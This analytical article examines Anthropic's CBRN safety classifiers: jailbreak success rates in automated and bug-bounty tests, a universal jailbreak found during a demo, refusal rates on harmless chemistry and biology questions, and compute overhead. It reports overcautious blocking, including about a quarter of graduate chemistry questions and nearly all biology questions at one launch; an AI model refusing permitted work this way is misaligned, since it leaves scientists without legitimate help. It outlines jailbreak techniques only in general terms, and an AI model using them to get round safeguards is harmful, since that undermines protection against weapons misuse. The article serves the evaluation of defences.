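Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessments flag 94% of high-priority conversations and have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. The assessments cover many kinds of harm, so this finding does not show that the CBRN classifiers failed.

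Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He outlined legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies.

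## How much did the classifiers block, and at what cost in refusals and computing?

Anthropic tested its chemical-weapons classifiers by running the same set of machine-generated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without them. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them.

### The automated test

All the attacks targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues built the attacks from simpler techniques, including published jailbreaks, methods that Anthropic's red teamers had used against earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, and only if that answer still resembled the answer to the original question.

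The researchers also set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Some of these were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers.

Anthropic's announcement and paper differ on which attacks produced the 4.4% success rate. The announcement attributes it to 10,000 synthetic prompts, while the paper reports that the system refused over 95% of the held-out attacks. The paper is probably right, because in the separate check for answers stopped too late, the same system blocked 96.70% of 10,000 outputs. At most 3.30% of those attacks could have succeeded, so the 4.4% must come from a different, harder set.

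A 4.4% success rate on the 5,681 held-out attacks is about 250 successes. If those attacks were among the 10,000, they account for at least 250 of the 330 outputs that the system failed to block. The other 4,319 attacks would then have got through at most 1.9% of the time, less than half as often as the held-out ones.

The held-out attacks were excluded from the classifiers' training, but some were probably used to set the blocking thresholds. Anthropic chose those thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, and it describes the held-out attacks as a subset of that dataset. That would make the 4.4% optimistic, but only a little, because tuning two thresholds can't fit thousands of attacks very closely.

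Developing the system against the same test over many rounds could matter more. The paper recommends combining jailbreaks to create a good test set for "hill climbing", which means repeatedly adjusting a system to improve its score. If Anthropic worked this way, it may have fitted many design choices besides the thresholds to these particular attacks. The 5,681 attacks also share ten questions and a limited stock of techniques, so they provide much less evidence than 5,681 independent attacks would.

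No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. But a participant in the February 2025 demo found a universal jailbreak within a week, probably against the same system.

### The same comparison on bug-bounty prompts

For the prototype system, the researchers also ran the random tenth of bug-bounty prompts against other combinations of safeguards. About 16% of these prompts worked on a helpful-only model, and about 14% worked on a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

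Attacks on the safety-trained model succeeded 86% of the time in the automated test but 14% of the time in the bounty sample, mainly because the attacks were selected differently. The automated test included only attacks that had worked on a helpful-only model, whereas the bounty sample included failed experiments and prompts that had drifted away from the original question. The automated test also had a lower threshold for success, requiring a quarter of the unguarded model's detail instead of half.

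Dividing the bounty results by 16% gives a rough idea of how they would look after similar selection:

| Safeguards | Prototype: success on bounty prompts | Prototype: share of the helpful-only rate | Chemical-weapons system: success in automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | 16% | 100% | About 100%, by selection |
| Safety training | 14% | 88% | 86% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | 13% | Not reported |
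| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 3% | 4.4% |

The two tests now agree closely. In both, safety training stopped only about one in seven or eight of the attacks that could work, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. The comparison is approximate because the published bounty figures are rounded and the tests use different pass marks.

Similar percentages do not show that the two systems are equally robust. The bounty participants wrote their prompts while attacking the prototype and could learn from what it blocked, whereas the attacks on the chemical-weapons system could not be adapted to it.

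The same problem affects the improved CBRN classifiers, which Anthropic built from Claude 3.5 Haiku after the bounty. They let through even fewer of the sampled prompts than the prototype did, but Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be representative.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The paper gives several refusal rates, which cover different classifiers and different kinds of traffic.

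| Classifiers | Measured on | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype system (CBRN) | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
| Improved CBRN classifiers | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons system | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Chemical-weapons system | 1,000 chemistry conversations | 3.4 percentage points more than without classifiers |
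| Chemical-weapons system | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% |
| Chemical-weapons system | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The fall in refusals from 44% to 1.74% is the best evidence that Anthropic could make CBRN classifiers much less intrusive. The further fall to 0.38 percentage points is harder to interpret because that system had the narrower task of blocking chemical-weapons content.

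The increase in refusals, 0.38 percentage points, amounts to 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. Anthropic described it as not statistically significant in its announcement. However, the classifiers can only add refusals to those the model already makes, so if the researchers ran the same answers with and without them, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The only uncertainty would then be how well the sample represents other traffic. A standard 95% interval for a count of 19 runs from about 11 to 30, or 0.23% to 0.59% of conversations. At the measured rate, a service with a million conversations a day would block 3,800 more of them.

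When Anthropic set the thresholds, it also decided roughly how many refusals it would accept. It allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of additional false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries. It also allowed up to 5 additional percentage points on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

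### The burden on chemists

The average refusal rate across all traffic doesn't show which users are affected most. Most people never ask about chemistry, so a classifier for chemical weapons can block very few conversations overall and still regularly interfere with chemists' work.

The researchers used Claude to pick out WildChat conversations about chemistry, then sampled 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of these without the classifiers. The classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic.

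The system blocked difficult questions much more often, including about one in four GPQA chemistry questions, compared with one in 67 from MMLU. Presumably, advanced chemistry looks more like the restricted material, and a small classifier has trouble telling them apart. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited abilities and expect better models to overcome it. In their experiments, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness.

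However, they ran that comparison with robustness fixed at only 20%, far below what a deployed system would need. The trend is encouraging, but the comparison does not show how many harmless questions a larger classifier would block if it had to stop 95% of attacks.

Another remedy is to add to a classifier's constitution the kinds of harmless request it wrongly blocks, then retrain it. This reduced false positives in early experiments by Sharma and colleagues, and Anthropic later used a similar approach on a much larger scale for biology.

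### Where the 23.7% comes from

The researchers estimated the chemical-weapons system's 23.7% inference overhead from Anthropic's list prices. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, in which the average input had 19,322.88 tokens and the average answer 607.22. They then multiplied the tokens each model would process by those prices.

The paper does not give those prices, but other sources can be used to rebuild the calculation. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists the smaller model at $0.80 and $4.

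| Step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads the input | 19,322.88 | $3.00 | 5.797 cents |
| Sonnet writes the answer | 607.22 | $15.00 | 0.911 cents |
| Input classifier reads the input | 19,322.88 | $0.80 | 1.546 cents |
| Output classifier reads the answer | 607.22 | $0.80 | 0.049 cents |

The input classifier also produces one token as its verdict, at negligible cost. The output classifier only computes scores, so it produces no tokens. Together, the classifiers add 1.595 cents to an exchange that would otherwise cost 6.708 cents, an increase of 23.8%. Rounding could explain the small difference from the published figure.

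About 97% of the added cost comes from the input classifier, because the average input is more than 30 times as long as the average answer. The overhead therefore depends heavily on the lengths of inputs and answers. At the same prices, it is about 9% for an exchange with 500 tokens in each direction. For very long inputs, it approaches 27%, the ratio of the two models' input prices.

List prices are also an imperfect guide to computing use. Anthropic had cut Haiku's prices from $1 and $5 on 5 December 2024 (Willison, 2024). At the old prices, the overhead would have been 29.7% for the same amount of computing.

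The estimate assumes that Anthropic caches the instructions wrapped around each conversation, so the classifiers don't process them every time. For simplicity, it also assumes that the output classifier reads each complete answer once, although the real system scores answers as the model writes them. The estimate does not measure how long users wait.

By the same method, the prototype's classifiers, which were as large as the model they guarded, would add roughly 89% to the cost of an exchange at Sonnet prices. The paper doesn't include this figure, but Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the prototype took a lot of computing to run. Most of the saving in the later system came from using a smaller model for the classifiers.

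Prompted Sonnet classifiers would cost about as much as the prototype. Generating written reasoning before each verdict would raise the overhead to about 100%, because the two classifiers would produce an average of 483 extra tokens per exchange, billed at Sonnet's higher output price.

### Deployment with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind in May 2025, as part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic described their computing overhead as moderate and said it had reduced false positives significantly since the research phase, but gave no figure for either. It also let vetted organisations apply for exemptions if the classifiers interfered with legitimate work.

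The deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the February demo and had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that they might therefore be less robust than the earlier tests implied.

In automated tests, a release candidate blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attacks built from 25 expert-written biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks from the earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that the bounty participants had attacked. This comparison again favours the newer system, because the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

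Anthropic also ran the classifiers on two public tests of potentially dangerous knowledge. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions or answers in WMDP and 72.3% in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic had not expected them to block everything, because both tests leave out the most hazardous material. For the same reason, it is unclear whether a higher figure is better, since blocking a question that only resembles dangerous work may prevent misuse but may also stop a virologist from getting help.

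Anthropic tested how quickly it could fix weaknesses by dividing about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half. It used a language model to write variations on the earlier attacks, then trained a new classifier on them. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could take days.

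But the new classifier also blocked more harmless questions, raising the false-positive rate on GPQA biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably offset the increase. Without them, a series of such fixes could make a model much less useful to biologists.

### The 2026 production system

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published figures for four later designs, all using classifiers that screen for CBRN weapons content. The costs are relative to the original pair of classifiers.

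| Design | Relative computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic described the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 paper as the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues' own table shows a much smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system.

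The two rates behind the 87% figure differ in several ways. The 2025 system covered only chemical weapons, and its rate came from 19 additional refusals in a small sample of conversations. The 2026 rate is a share of queries, and one conversation may contain many, so part of the apparent drop could come from counting queries instead of conversations.

Even the refusal rates within the table are not perfectly comparable. According to the appendix, they come from each system's first week on production traffic, but according to the main text, the final 0.05% comes from a full month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without affecting what users see, so the figure is the share of queries the system would have refused. Small differences between the rates might reflect changes in users as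 much as changes in the classifiers.

The fall in computation is better supported, and two changes explain most of it. In the cascade, the small first-stage classifier used about 77% of the computation because it had to read everything. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost none leaves 23% of the cascade's 27.8, or 6.4. The probe also sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, compared with about 10% before, which reduces the total to 3.5, the published figure.

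The earlier drop from 150 to 27.8 came mostly from updating the second-stage classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that, with newer models and more efficient software, this classifier alone needed only a third of the compute. The cascade then cut the remaining compute by a bit less than half.

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. This fits the 2025 estimate, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. But Anthropic calculated the 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, whereas the system guarded Sonnet 4.5, which takes less compute to run, so the percentage for Sonnet is probably higher.

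### Rerouted requests in newer models

Anthropic later accepted far more false positives for a more capable model. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, sent blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They covered cybersecurity and other areas as well as biology, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries for the CBRN classifiers.

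Again, the average hid large differences between users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. In August, its retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests. Health questions and biology lessons became much less likely to trigger the classifier. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered it, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

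In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with Claude Fable 5.1, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The biology figure probably refers to the August improvement rather than a second cut of the same size. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

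A false positive can also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before Claude has written anything. Blocks at that stage are free in most other categories. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.
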